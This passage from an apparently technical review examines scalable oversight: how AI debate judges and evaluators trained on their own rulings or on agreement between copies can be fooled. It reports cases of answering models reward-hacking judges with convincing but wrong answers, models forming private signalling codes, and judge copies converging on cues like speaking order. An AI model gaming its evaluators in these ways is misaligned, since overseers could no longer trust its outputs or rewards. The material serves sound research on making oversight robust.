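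If the limit is 16, the correct count is six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). But a judge that accepts 2 and every odd number above 1 as prime would also count 9 and 15, making eight. If Alice truthfully claims six, Bob can steer the dispute to the number 9 in four steps, and the judge will rule against her when she says 9 is not prime. If she claims eight and gives the judge's counts at every step, Bob has no winning challenge, so perfect play produces the answer eight.

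The lie is easier to defend than the truth with this judge. The judge could also predict its own rulings perfectly, so training on them would not correct its mistake about 9. Debate extends the judge's final check to much larger questions, whether or not that check is correct.

A pretrained model can already identify 9 as not prime, so for many questions it starts with a sound final check that debate can build on. But training the judge on who wins its debates does nothing to preserve that check once an easier cue is available.

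Experiments with frozen judges give the reply mixed support. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped on code and logic problems only when it was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening position, and further rebuttals neither helped nor hurt. That looks more like a judge relying on the critic's knowledge than one detecting a lie through questioning. But in Kenton and colleagues' experiment with the weakened judge, letting the answering model rebut the critic's bluffs did help. The judge's verdicts tracked the true answers for longer, and the answering model's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy with the stronger judge and no rebuttal.

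### Prover–verifier games

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a judge (the verifier) together with a more capable model that tries to persuade it (the prover), but they gave the judge true labels in training. The verifier must answer a yes-or-no question. The prover sends it one message and always argues for "yes", even when the answer is no. They wanted the verifier to be *complete*, meaning that some prover can always convince it when the answer is yes, and *sound*, meaning that no prover can convince it when the answer is no.

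True labels are not enough, because the result also depends on whether the verifier or the prover commits to a strategy first. If the verifier commits first, it has to choose a rule that will withstand the best attack the prover can find. Anil and colleagues prove that such a game is at equilibrium exactly when the verifier's rule is complete and sound. If the prover commits first, the verifier will adapt to whatever it sends, so the prover's best strategy is to send messages that carry no information, a failure Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone". If both choose at once, a sound rule is an equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover. The verifier must also choose its rule before it sees the question, since otherwise it could fix its output to the right answer and learn nothing about checking.

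*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) proves a similar result for a verifier that faces both a helpful and a "sneaky" prover. The verifier's loss in that proof still depends on whether each solution is correct.

Anil and colleagues tested the idea with small neural networks. In one task, the verifier had to determine the colour of a plus sign in a 10-by-10 image, but it could see only part of the image and relied on the prover to tell it where to look. The verifier's accuracy during training might have come from recognising some giveaway in that particular prover's messages, so they froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it, or optimised the messages directly. The verifier had a precision of 1.0 against the improved prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages.

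They also trained a verifier with a cooperative prover that always argued for the correct answer. It scored zero in the same tests, although it was trained on true labels. They report this score as precision but also call it specificity, which fits better with the verifier's perfect recall. A specificity of zero means the verifier said "yes" in every case where the answer was no. Its training included no dishonest messages, so it had no incentive to learn to reject them.

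If the verifier in this game trained on its own answers instead of true labels, it could answer "yes" to everything. It would predict itself perfectly and the prover would always get the answer it is rewarded for, so training would change neither of them. Debate prevents this because one side has to lose, but the judge could still predict itself perfectly by always ruling for the last speaker.

### Private codes

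Models trained to cooperate can also develop signals that mean nothing to anyone else. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) examines systems in which a selector picks a few words from a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. The words are supposed to explain the classification. Both models are trained on true labels, with the shared goal of accurate classification.

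The selector can often work out the label from the full text and signal it to the predictor through its choice of words. It might pick the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one, or a full stop for positive and a comma for negative. The predictor would then be right every time, even though the selected words would explain nothing about why the review was positive or negative. In one negative review that compared a beer to swamp water, a cooperative system selected "looks" with the full stop before it, and the word "no" twice.

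The remedy was a third model that tries to predict the label from the words the selector leaves out. The selector loses reward if the third model succeeds, so it has to select the words whose meaning indicates the label. With this addition, the system selected phrases such as "pretty gross" and "no lacing" from the same review.

The judge and debaters are unlikely to develop a private code that reliably marks the honest side, because the dishonest side would start using it too. A judge that trains on its own rulings also has no true labels to keep such a code accurate, so the judge and debaters can settle on phrases that win debates but have no connection to the correct answer.

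### When one model answers and judges

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives the most direct measurements of what happens when a model trains on its own approval, though in question answering rather than debate. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems, then judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. After two rounds, Zhou tested it on 1,319 new problems and compared its final answers with an answer key not used in training.

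The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed near 0.20. The difference between the two, called the judge–truth gap, reached about 0.74. If a developer used the accepted answers as labels to train a judge, at least 78% of them would be wrong.

Zhou derives the gap from the judge's two kinds of error:

```
gap = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted
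      − accuracy × share of correct answers rejected
```

The gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy, so it can't be large when a model is usually right. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's extended reasoning. In a separate test with reasoning turned on, accuracy was 84% before training and the gap was only 0.09. On TruthfulQA, where the model was 89% accurate, the judge slightly underestimated the model's accuracy.

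Before training, the judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. Because so few answers were correct, wrong ones accounted for about 51 of the 72 percentage points in the initial acceptance rate. Training then produced more answers of the kind the judge already got wrong. When Zhou kept the original judge frozen and showed it the new wrong answers, it accepted 89% of them on a smaller test set, up from 65%. The increase therefore came from changes in the answers, not in the judge's standards. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

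The same answers also fooled judges that had taken no part in training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

Requiring judges from three model families to agree still let through more than half of the wrong answers. When Zhou used this unanimous verdict as the training reward, the model learned to satisfy all three judges, and the share of its wrong answers that they all accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge that was not used in the reward also accepted wrong answers more often.

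In a control run, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the answer key and left everything else the same. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the judge–truth gap barely changed, so the inflation had come from rewarding the judge's approval, not from the training algorithm.

### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring helped only modestly. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, compared with about 90% for the ordinary judge. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer first and accept the proposed answer only if the two matched. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, although it could see the proposed answer throughout.

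Zhou attributes the difference to the judge's independence from the proposed answer. A judge that works out its own answer can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7%. The judge that was only given instructions went far above that limit, so the proposed answer must have influenced it. When Zhou made the judge solve each problem without seeing the proposed answer and used whether the two answers matched as the training reward, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the change prevented the inflation without making the model better at mathematics.

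This method uses no outside labels. It relies on the starting model's own ability to solve the problems, which is about 93% when it has room to reason. On programming problems, where Zhou selected the judge's favourite of 16 candidate programs instead of training, having the judge answer first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64. The method therefore helps least with the questions debate is meant for, which are those the judge can't answer alone. If a judge could solve only 30% of its questions, the limit on false acceptance would be 70%.

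Zhou worked alone, and most of the training experiments use school mathematics with reasoning suppressed. In a repeat with Gemma-3-12B, the judge's acceptance rate became inflated in three of five runs and did not change in the other two, so the failure does not always occur. In the Gemma runs, the model that solved the problems first also had 2,048 tokens for reasoning, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge, which may explain part of its advantage. Zhou also notes that an opponent in a debate might expose errors that a lone judge misses.

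*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) removed one of these limitations by using answering models that wrote out worked solutions, and it kept the judges frozen. Across 12 pairings of small answering models and judges, no pairing improved average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points, while the judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where it was recorded. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model as the judge, acceptance rose from 62% to 100% and accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Training on true answers raised the larger answering model's accuracy by about 5 points but gave no detectable gain for the smaller one. It is therefore unclear whether the judge kept the smaller model from improving, though the judge may well explain the collapse in accuracy.

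Judges that started out better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones were generally fooled less in the end, but even the best judge accepted about half of the wrong solutions late in training. One of these solutions correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

### Evaluators that train alongside the models they score

Two systems from 2026 train an evaluator together with an answering model, though neither uses debate. Both teams recognised the circularity and tried to avoid it.

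In *J-Zero*, one model writes tasks, another solves them, and a judge scores the solutions. The developers never take the judge's training labels from its own scores. Instead, they train it on pairs of responses and assume which is better from how the models produced each one. They rank the solver's answer above the task-writer's answer to the same task, because only the solver is trained to answer well. They also rank an answer assembled from solved subtasks above one the solver wrote in a single attempt. The system beat comparable methods by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on open-ended ones. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, whereas the alternatives declined after two.

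These labels are better than the judge's own rulings, but they still partly depend on the judge. The solver is trained to raise the score the judge gives it, so if it learns to exploit the judge, its exploitative answers still rank above the task-writer's, and the judge learns to prefer them. The subtask pairs have less of this problem because the solver contributes to both answers, but they assume that splitting up a task improves the result, which may not be true of every task. The gains on checkable tasks suggest that the assumptions held well enough there.

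*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes an evaluator that writes a list of yes-or-no criteria for each set of responses. A separate frozen model applies the criteria. Part of the evaluator's reward needs no labels and encourages criteria that divide the responses. If a share v of the responses meets a criterion, it earns v(1 − v), which is highest when half of them pass. A criterion that 75% of responses meet earns 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. Swapping every yes and no leaves 25% passing and earns the same reward, but reverses the ranking.

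The developers note this reversal and add a second reward to settle the direction. They apply the evaluator's criteria to responses with a known ranking and reward the evaluator for reproducing that ranking. A model trained with the combined system now answers tens of millions of requests a day in WeChat's search service. The ranked responses can settle the direction only for criteria that also apply to them, and even a criterion that ranks them correctly could still reward the wrong feature in the answering model's newer responses.

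## What generative adversarial networks show about judges trained against debaters

Debaters look for new cues, and the judge learns to ignore them. Researchers have studied a similar contest since 2014 in generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains one neural network, the generator, to produce fake samples such as images, and another, the discriminator, to tell them from real ones. The experiments below used image generators, toy problems and language models that write answers, and none of them trained a judge of debates.

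### The discriminator's best answer

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator turns random noise into a sample x, and the discriminator outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the following value and the generator to lower it:

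```
V = average of log D(x) over real samples
    + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated samples
```

For a fixed generator, the best output can be worked out separately for each possible sample. Let p_data be the probability of x among real samples and p_gen its probability among generated ones. The sample then contributes p_data log D + p_gen log(1 − D) to V. This is highest where its slope is zero, which means p_data/D = p_gen/(1 − D), so the best output is

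```
D(x) = p_data / (p_data + p_gen)
```

If some kind of image makes up 3% of the real samples and 1% of the generated ones, the discriminator should give it a 0.75 probability of being real. Once the generator matches the real data, the best output is 1/2 for every sample, because the discriminator can no longer tell real samples from generated ones. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that matching the real data is the generator's best possible result. Their proof that training reaches this result assumes that both networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the generator. In their experiments, they gave the discriminator one training step for each generator step.

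The same formula applies to a debate judge that learns from outside labels. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Alice or Bob has the correct answer. After reading a transcript, the best probability the judge can give that Alice is right is the chance of that transcript if she is right, divided by the sum of that chance and the chance of the same transcript if Bob is right. If the debaters become so evenly matched that every transcript is equally likely in both cases, the judge can do no better than 1/2, and the reward it gives stops favouring the honest side. This outcome is a success for a GAN developer, who can then discard the discriminator, but a failure for a debate developer, who needs the judge's verdicts.

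### Why training can run in circles

A GAN may never reach that point. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, show this with an example in which each network has a single parameter. Every real sample is the number 0. The generator always produces the same number θ, and the discriminator gives any number x a suspicion score of ψx. With a linear loss, the discriminator adjusts ψ to raise the product ψθ while the generator adjusts θ to lower it. The only equilibrium is θ = 0 and ψ = 0. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, the updates are

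```
new θ = θ − 0.1ψ
new ψ = ψ + 0.1θ
```

Squaring and adding the new values gives 1.01(θ² + ψ²), because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.01. Starting from θ = 1 and ψ = 0, the distance after 100 steps is 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64.

| Step | θ | ψ | Distance | Distance with a gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
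| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.63 |
| 63 | 1.37 | −0.01 | 1.37 | 0.04 |
| 100 | −1.41 | −0.85 | 1.64 | 0.008 |

By step 16 the generator has reached the real data at 0, but the discriminator's slope is near its steepest and pushes the generator past it. The slope reverses only after the generator has moved well beyond 0, and by step 63 the pair has gone all the way round the equilibrium. Each update is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the pair's current position, so a step of any size takes the pair further away. Smaller steps slow this outward movement but don't make the pair converge. With infinitely small steps, the pair would circle forever at a constant distance. Mescheder and colleagues also found stable cycles when they updated the two networks alternately.

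A gradient penalty penalizes the discriminator for a steep slope at the real data. Here it changes the second update to ψ + 0.1(θ − γψ), where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The last column of the table uses γ = 1. The slope now shrinks when the generator reaches 0, where nothing reduced it before. For larger networks, Mescheder and colleagues prove convergence only from a starting point close to equilibrium. The proof also assumes small steps, a generator that can reproduce the data exactly and a discriminator that can detect any departure from it. In their experiments, the penalty allowed stable training on all 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photo collection, whereas without it the generator soon produced little variety. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) proves that training with a newer loss also goes in circles on the one-parameter example, and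 that gradient penalties again make it converge locally.

### Forgetting old fakes

A discriminator usually trains only on the generator's current output, so it can lose the ability to recognise earlier fakes. Liang, Li and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*. They trained a GAN on handwritten digits and saved 70,000 generated images at regular intervals. They then trained one new discriminator on the sets in order, without showing it earlier sets again. After each new set, it became much worse at recognising fakes from the previous set.

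Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, observed forgetting during ordinary GAN training. Their real data formed eight clusters arranged in a ring. The generator's samples bunched together in one small region, which moved around the ring indefinitely. At step 3,500, the discriminator classified the fakes from step 3,000 as real, so the generator could fool the discriminator by returning to them. On handwritten digits, they tracked the discriminator's scores for a few old fakes from step 10,000 to step 200,000, and the scores fluctuated seemingly at random. With a gradient penalty, the scores stayed below 0.5, meaning the discriminator still classified the old fakes correctly.

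One remedy is replay, which mixes the generator's old fakes into the discriminator's training data. Thanh-Tung and Tran tried it on the one-number example, with a small neural network as the discriminator. Adding a single old fake on the far side of the real data left only a slight oscillation, because the discriminator now had to score the real number above fakes on both sides. They warn that the number of old fakes needed to represent past output grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Liang and colleagues describe an earlier method that filled half of each training batch with old fakes, and point out that this halves the number of current ones.

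Liang and colleagues therefore protected the discriminator's weights instead of storing samples. They penalised changes to each weight in proportion to how much it had mattered for recognising earlier fakes. On the eight clusters, this raised the average inception score, a rough measure of quality and variety, from 2.8 to 7.7 over ten runs, compared with about 7.9 for real data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a measure of distance from the real images fell from 41.4 to 34.8 for a basic GAN, but only from 30.2 to 29.7 for one that already used a gradient penalty, so the two remedies probably overlap.

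A debate judge could forget in the same way even if all its labels were correct. Suppose dishonest debaters pad their speeches, and the judge learns from an answer key to distrust padding. The debaters stop padding, and eventually the judge's training data contain no padded speeches to maintain its distrust. Later training may then erase that distrust, and padding would work again. Keeping some old padded debates in the training data, with their answer-key verdicts, should prevent this.

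### Language models as discriminators

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes a 2016 proof that one standard way of inferring a reward from expert demonstrations is equivalent to training a GAN, with the discriminator supplying the reward. Several recent projects apply this idea to language models.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* uses a co-trained judge as the discriminator. The judge sees a question and an answer, and estimates the probability that the answer came from a set of reference answers rather than the current answering model. That probability is the answering model's only reward. The researchers tested the method on three tasks where they could check correctness, but they did not use the check in training.

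| Task | Rewarded by the judge | Rewarded for correctness | Fine-tuned on the references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.949 | 0.938 | 0.005 |
| Combining given numbers to reach a target | 0.878 | 0.858 | 0.449 |
| Deriving a molecule's chemical formula | 0.816 | 0.679 | 0.945 |

The scores are the share of correct answers, except that the second task gives partial credit for well-formed wrong ones. The judge did about as well as the correctness check on the first two tasks, within the margin of error, and better on the third. The researchers suggest that a graded score can still guide a model when all its attempts are wrong, while a right-or-wrong reward gives it nothing to learn from. But the runs with a judge lasted longer, and the judge often had to be much larger than the answering model. On the number puzzle, training with a judge the same size as the answering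 model led to a score of only 0.718.

Besides the references, the judge had instructions. For multiplication, they described a reference as the exact product, and for the number puzzle, they listed the rules of a valid solution. A pretrained judge could use these descriptions before it had seen any references.

On multiplication, the judge's accuracy fell towards 50% as the answers improved, much as Goodfellow and colleagues' formula predicts. Its scores still tended to be higher for answers with smaller errors, so the judge wasn't useless even when its accuracy was near 50%.

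Another experiment compared a co-trained judge with a frozen one. The answering model was told to write research abstracts. The reference abstracts were all biomedical, but its instructions did not mention biomedicine. The frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, knew the subject and saw a real abstract beside each generated one. Even so, the reward rose steadily while the model settled on a single theme outside biomedicine. Of the 128 abstracts it wrote at the end, 125 were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a co-trained judge, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical and stayed about as varied as at the start.

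For the grant abstracts mentioned in the first section, the researchers used replay by filling a third of each of the judge's training batches with old generated abstracts and their matching references. They also computed rewards with a slowly updated copy of the judge, and skipped most of the judge's updates while its accuracy was above 75%. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts still fell and recovered repeatedly, but its accuracy on old ones stayed high. Replay should have this effect, but the comparison doesn't show how much a judge of this size would have forgotten without replay.

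Human experts shown a real abstract and a generated one mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, slightly more often than chance. Five language models made this mistake about 35% of the time. The answering model was given only the title of each grant, so it had no experimental results to report. Yet one of its most convincing abstracts claimed that a new treatment had outperformed a leading drug candidate in mice with kidney injury. The model had learned that real applications describe promising early findings, and the judge rewarded it for including them. When a question has only one right answer, as in multiplication, an answer that matches the reference is correct, but a grant abstract can closely resemble real ones and still be false.

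Other projects tie the discriminator more directly to correctness. *AIRL-S* (2025) trains a discriminator to score individual reasoning steps, using a reference set that contains only solutions with correct final answers. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a discriminator trained on human demonstrations with a separate correctness check.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a model to write poor answers that a reward model scores highly, then add those answers to the reward model's training data. They report that this makes reward hacking less likely. The method needs some way other than the reward model's own score to identify the answers as poor, because that score is high.

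### Converging without real data

All these discriminators are trained on labels that don't depend on their own outputs, which a judge trained on its own results lacks. An image is either a real photograph or a generated one, whatever the discriminator outputs. These labels also rule out the reversed verdicts discussed earlier, since a discriminator that calls every real image fake gets the worst possible score.

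In the one-parameter example, the gradient penalty makes the generator converge on whatever number those labels mark as real, even if they are wrong. Suppose a mistake in the data makes every "real" sample 3 instead of 0. The discriminator then tries to raise ψ(θ − 3). If θ starts at 4, the distances from equilibrium are the same as in the table, and with the penalty the generator converges smoothly on 3.

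Now suppose there are no real samples, and the discriminator uses output it has already accepted in their place. This generator produces only one number, so the "real" and generated samples are both θ. Their contributions cancel, and only the penalty still changes the discriminator. The penalty shrinks the discriminator's slope to zero, and the generator stops moving. If θ starts at 1 and ψ at 0.5, θ settles at 0.5. If ψ starts at 0, θ stays at 1. Both runs converge without cycling, but the result depends entirely on the starting values.

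A judge trained on who wins its debates is in a similar position, although the example is much simpler than a debate. A pretrained judge also starts with far more knowledge than an arbitrary slope provides, but stabilising its training adds no information about which side is correct.

Replay has the same limitation. It works in a GAN because an old fake never becomes real, and it would work for debates whose verdicts come from an answer key because the correct answer doesn't change either. But if the stored verdicts are the judge's own, replay preserves its old mistakes along with everything else it learned.

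Debate has one advantage over a GAN, which is that an honest debater has a reason to expose the other side's tricks, while a generator always works against the discriminator. A judge with outside labels might therefore learn to resist a new trick sooner than a discriminator would.

Cycling, in which a judge's accuracy on labelled debates repeatedly falls and recovers, is a less useful warning sign when the judge trains on its own rulings. Accuracy recovers because training on the labels corrects the judge. Without labels, the judge can settle into relying on a cue such as length and never cycle.

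## Rewarding a judge for agreeing with copies of itself

Rewarding a judge for matching copies of itself requires neither an answer key nor a record of who won. Researchers first analysed such rewards for websites that collect reviews but can't check whether a reviewer is honest. They call the method peer prediction, which means rewarding people according to how their reports compare with other people's when nobody can verify the truth. The theorems below concern human raters, and in the experiments, programs were trained to play a card game. Neither involved a judge of debates, but the payoffs for such a judge are easy to work out.

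### Paying raters for matching reports

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, explain why paying raters simply for matching each other can give them a reason to misreport. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. After a bad experience, a buyer can calculate that the next buyer still has a 0.54 probability of a good one. If a website pays her for matching the next report, she should therefore report a good experience.

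Their remedy is to pay her according to how well her report predicts the next buyer's. The website uses her report to estimate the probability of each report the next buyer could give, then pays her the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the report that buyer gives. After a bad experience, an honest report earns −0.69 on average and a false one −0.75. (The website can add a constant to make the payments positive.) Miller and colleagues prove that honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rater can gain by lying if everyone else is honest.

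But raters may earn more if they all change their reports together. If every buyer in this example reports a good experience no matter what happened, each forecast gives the next report a probability of 0.71, and each buyer earns ln 0.71, or −0.34. Honest buyers earn only −0.63 on average. A buyer who alone reported a bad experience would earn −0.62, so nobody has a reason to do so. This equilibrium is uninformative because the reports don't depend on what anyone observed. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows how to adjust the payments so that honesty earns more than any other equilibrium when there are two possible signals. To make the adjustment, the website must know in advance how often each signal occurs, which is itself outside information.

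### What each judge earns

The sound-argument, reversed and last-speaker judges from the earlier comparison can play the same game, with a coin toss deciding who speaks last. Two copies of the sound-argument judge each misread one debate in ten, independently of each other. The probability that they agree, because both are right or both are wrong, is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Two copies of the reversed judge also agree with probability 0.82. Two copies of the last-speaker judge always agree, and so do two copies of a fourth judge that always rules for side A.

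Comparing each copy with the majority of a large group changes the scores but not the ranking. The independent misreadings mostly cancel out, so the majority of copies of the sound-argument judge is almost always right, and each copy matches it about 90% of the time. The two judges that ignore the arguments still score higher, at 100%.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a correction for crowd workers, who might save effort by declaring every image in a batch free of objectionable content. It subtracts the agreement that two workers would reach anyway, given how often each of them gives each answer. In its simplest form, applied to a judge, it uses three debates:

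```
reward = (1 if copy 1 and copy 2 agree on debate X, else 0)
       − (1 if copy 1's verdict on debate Y
               matches copy 2's verdict on debate Z, else 0)
```

Verdicts on two unrelated debates match half the time if each side wins half the debates, and every time if the judge always rules for side A.

| Judge | Agreement on the same debate | Agreement on unrelated debates | Corrected score | Correct verdicts |
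|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-argument judge | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 90% |
| Reversed judge | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 10% |
| Last-speaker judge | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Always rules for side A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 50% |

Rewarding a constant verdict would be a serious problem in practice, and the correction removes that reward. But the sound-argument judge and its mirror image still get the same score, and the last-speaker judge still gets the highest. When each side is correct half the time, a judge that is right with probability p gets a corrected score of (2p − 1)²/2. Because of the square, accuracies of 0.9 and 0.1 get the same score.

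The last-speaker judge earns so much because each side speaks last equally often. If side A spoke last in 80% of debates, verdicts on unrelated debates would match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the last-speaker judge would tie with the sound-argument judge at 0.32. If side A always spoke last, the last-speaker judge would earn nothing. A developer who randomises the speaking order to be fair to both sides therefore maximises the reward for relying on this cue.

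### Theorems that favour honest reports

Dasgupta and Ghosh state that working hard and reporting honestly is the equilibrium that pays every worker the most. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, call this property strong truthfulness. Their definition allows honest reporting to tie with strategies in which all the raters relabel their answers in the same way, as a reversed judge does. They consider this unlikely to matter in practice, because people would have to coordinate and would gain nothing by it, but copies of a reversed judge are already coordinated. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that the tie is unavoidable for a large class of methods that are not given the frequency of each signal. Supplying the frequencies wouldn't help in the coin-toss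 example either, since reversing every verdict leaves them unchanged.

Judges that give grades can also raise their score by merging neighbouring grades. A grader who thinks an essay deserves 2 out of 5 expects a second grader to give a 1, 2 or 3. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payments, both can earn more by reporting 1 for every essay they would have graded 1 or 2. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 student assessments on 104 grading questions from online courses. The condition that rules out such merging held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of the questions with more than three. Their own method counts two grades as a match if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Honest grading then earns at least as much as any other strategy, and more than grading without reading.

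A judge that only picks a winner may still form a more detailed impression than its verdict reveals. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, study raters who observe a number but can report only yes or no, so they need a cutoff. For several well-known payment methods, most of the equilibria found by assuming only two possible observations no longer exist. A theorem that makes this assumption therefore can't guarantee that copies of a judge will switch from A to B at the point where the evidence is evenly balanced.

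### The assumption that fails

In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, workers who make no effort are in effect tossing separate coins, so they agree no more often than chance. The model has no equivalent of speaking order, which every copy can see without effort. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown identified this gap in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), while studying students who grade one another's essays. A student can tell an essay's length, formatting and grammar at a glance. If all the students grade on those features, they will agree without having read the argument.

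They prove that a payment method can't guarantee that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium if it uses only the reports and isn't given the statistics of what raters observe. The proof relies on the fact that the reports don't show which observation they are based on. Suppose raters can observe two features of each essay, and reports based on the first feature earn more. If the first feature is the quality of the argument, honesty pays best. If the first feature is length and the second is quality, raters earn more by ignoring quality. The reports look the same in both cases, so the payments must be the same too.

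A second theorem counts the effort of careful reading against raters, so every rater can be strictly better off using the easy feature. A model doesn't get tired, but a limit on its reasoning could have a similar effect by making its careful judgments less consistent. The first theorem applies even if careful reading takes no extra effort.

Shnayder and colleagues respond that, for honesty to be safe, reporting the intended observation must earn more than raters could score by reporting any other feature. The observation must therefore be consistent between raters and vary across tasks. The sound-argument judge in the table fails this test. Gao and colleagues point out that raters could always create a suitably varied feature by applying a fixed scrambling rule to each item's description. A language model might not learn such a rule, but it could much more easily notice speech length, confident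 wording and bold type.

Experiments with people have given mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite several in which participants reported honestly and one in which they colluded on uninformative reports. Shnayder and colleagues note that one of the studies that found honest reporting offered many possible answers, which made it harder for participants to settle on a shared one. This may be easier for copies of a debate judge, which usually have only two answers to choose from.

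### How a convention sustains itself

The philosopher David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) why such an arrangement lasts. He described a convention as a regular way of solving a recurring coordination problem. Everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it and prefers to follow it as long as the others do, although a different rule would have worked just as well. For example, people who drive on the left need no reason to do so beyond the fact that others do.

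The corrected payoffs have the same structure. Each cell below gives the average reward for a copy that uses the rule on the left when the other copies use the rule at the top.

| Rule used by one copy | Others follow the sounder argument | Others reverse it | Others follow the last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounder argument | 0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Reversed | −0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Last speaker | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

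A copy of the judge gets the most reward by doing whatever the other copies do. If the others side with whoever speaks last, a copy that starts weighing the arguments loses its entire reward, even if it weighs them perfectly. The copies are then using a convention in the sense defined at the start, since they would get the same reward if they all sided with whoever speaks first.

Lewis's account does not explain how people first settle on a convention. Thomas Schelling had addressed this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) by asking people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place. Many chose Grand Central Station, which has no special advantage except that people think of it and expect others to think of it too. Schelling called such a choice a focal point.

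Copies of a judge can find a focal point more easily than people, who have to guess what a stranger will find obvious. The copies have the same weights and read the same transcript, and differ only in the random choices they make while generating text, so whatever stands out to one will usually stand out to the others. Training also updates the weights they share, so if one copy earns a reward for ruling in favour of a longer speech, every copy becomes more likely to favour longer speeches.

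The judge may start relying on the cue in the debates it finds hardest. When copies are evenly split on a debate, two of them agree with probability 0.5, the lowest possible value. A lean towards either side raises their agreement. If longer speeches produce a slight lean in all the copies, the reward will strengthen it, and no clear reading of the arguments will counteract it.

### Conventions in a card game

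In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) measured how private such conventions can become, using agents that learned to play Hanabi. In this cooperative card game, players see each other's cards but not their own. They give a limited number of hints about colour or number and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points. A hint can convey more than its literal meaning if both players have learned the same code.

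Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods. They compared how well each agent played with its training partner and with agents from other runs of the same method.

| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play plus predicting the status of cards | 24.09 | 17.65 |
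| Other-play plus predicting the status of cards | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The standard agents played almost perfectly with their own partners but failed with other agents' partners. One agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner read it as "play your second card". The agents also differed in network design, which probably made their codes less compatible. But *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) found the same failure in a tiny version of Hanabi among 30 runs of one algorithm that differed only in their random starting points.

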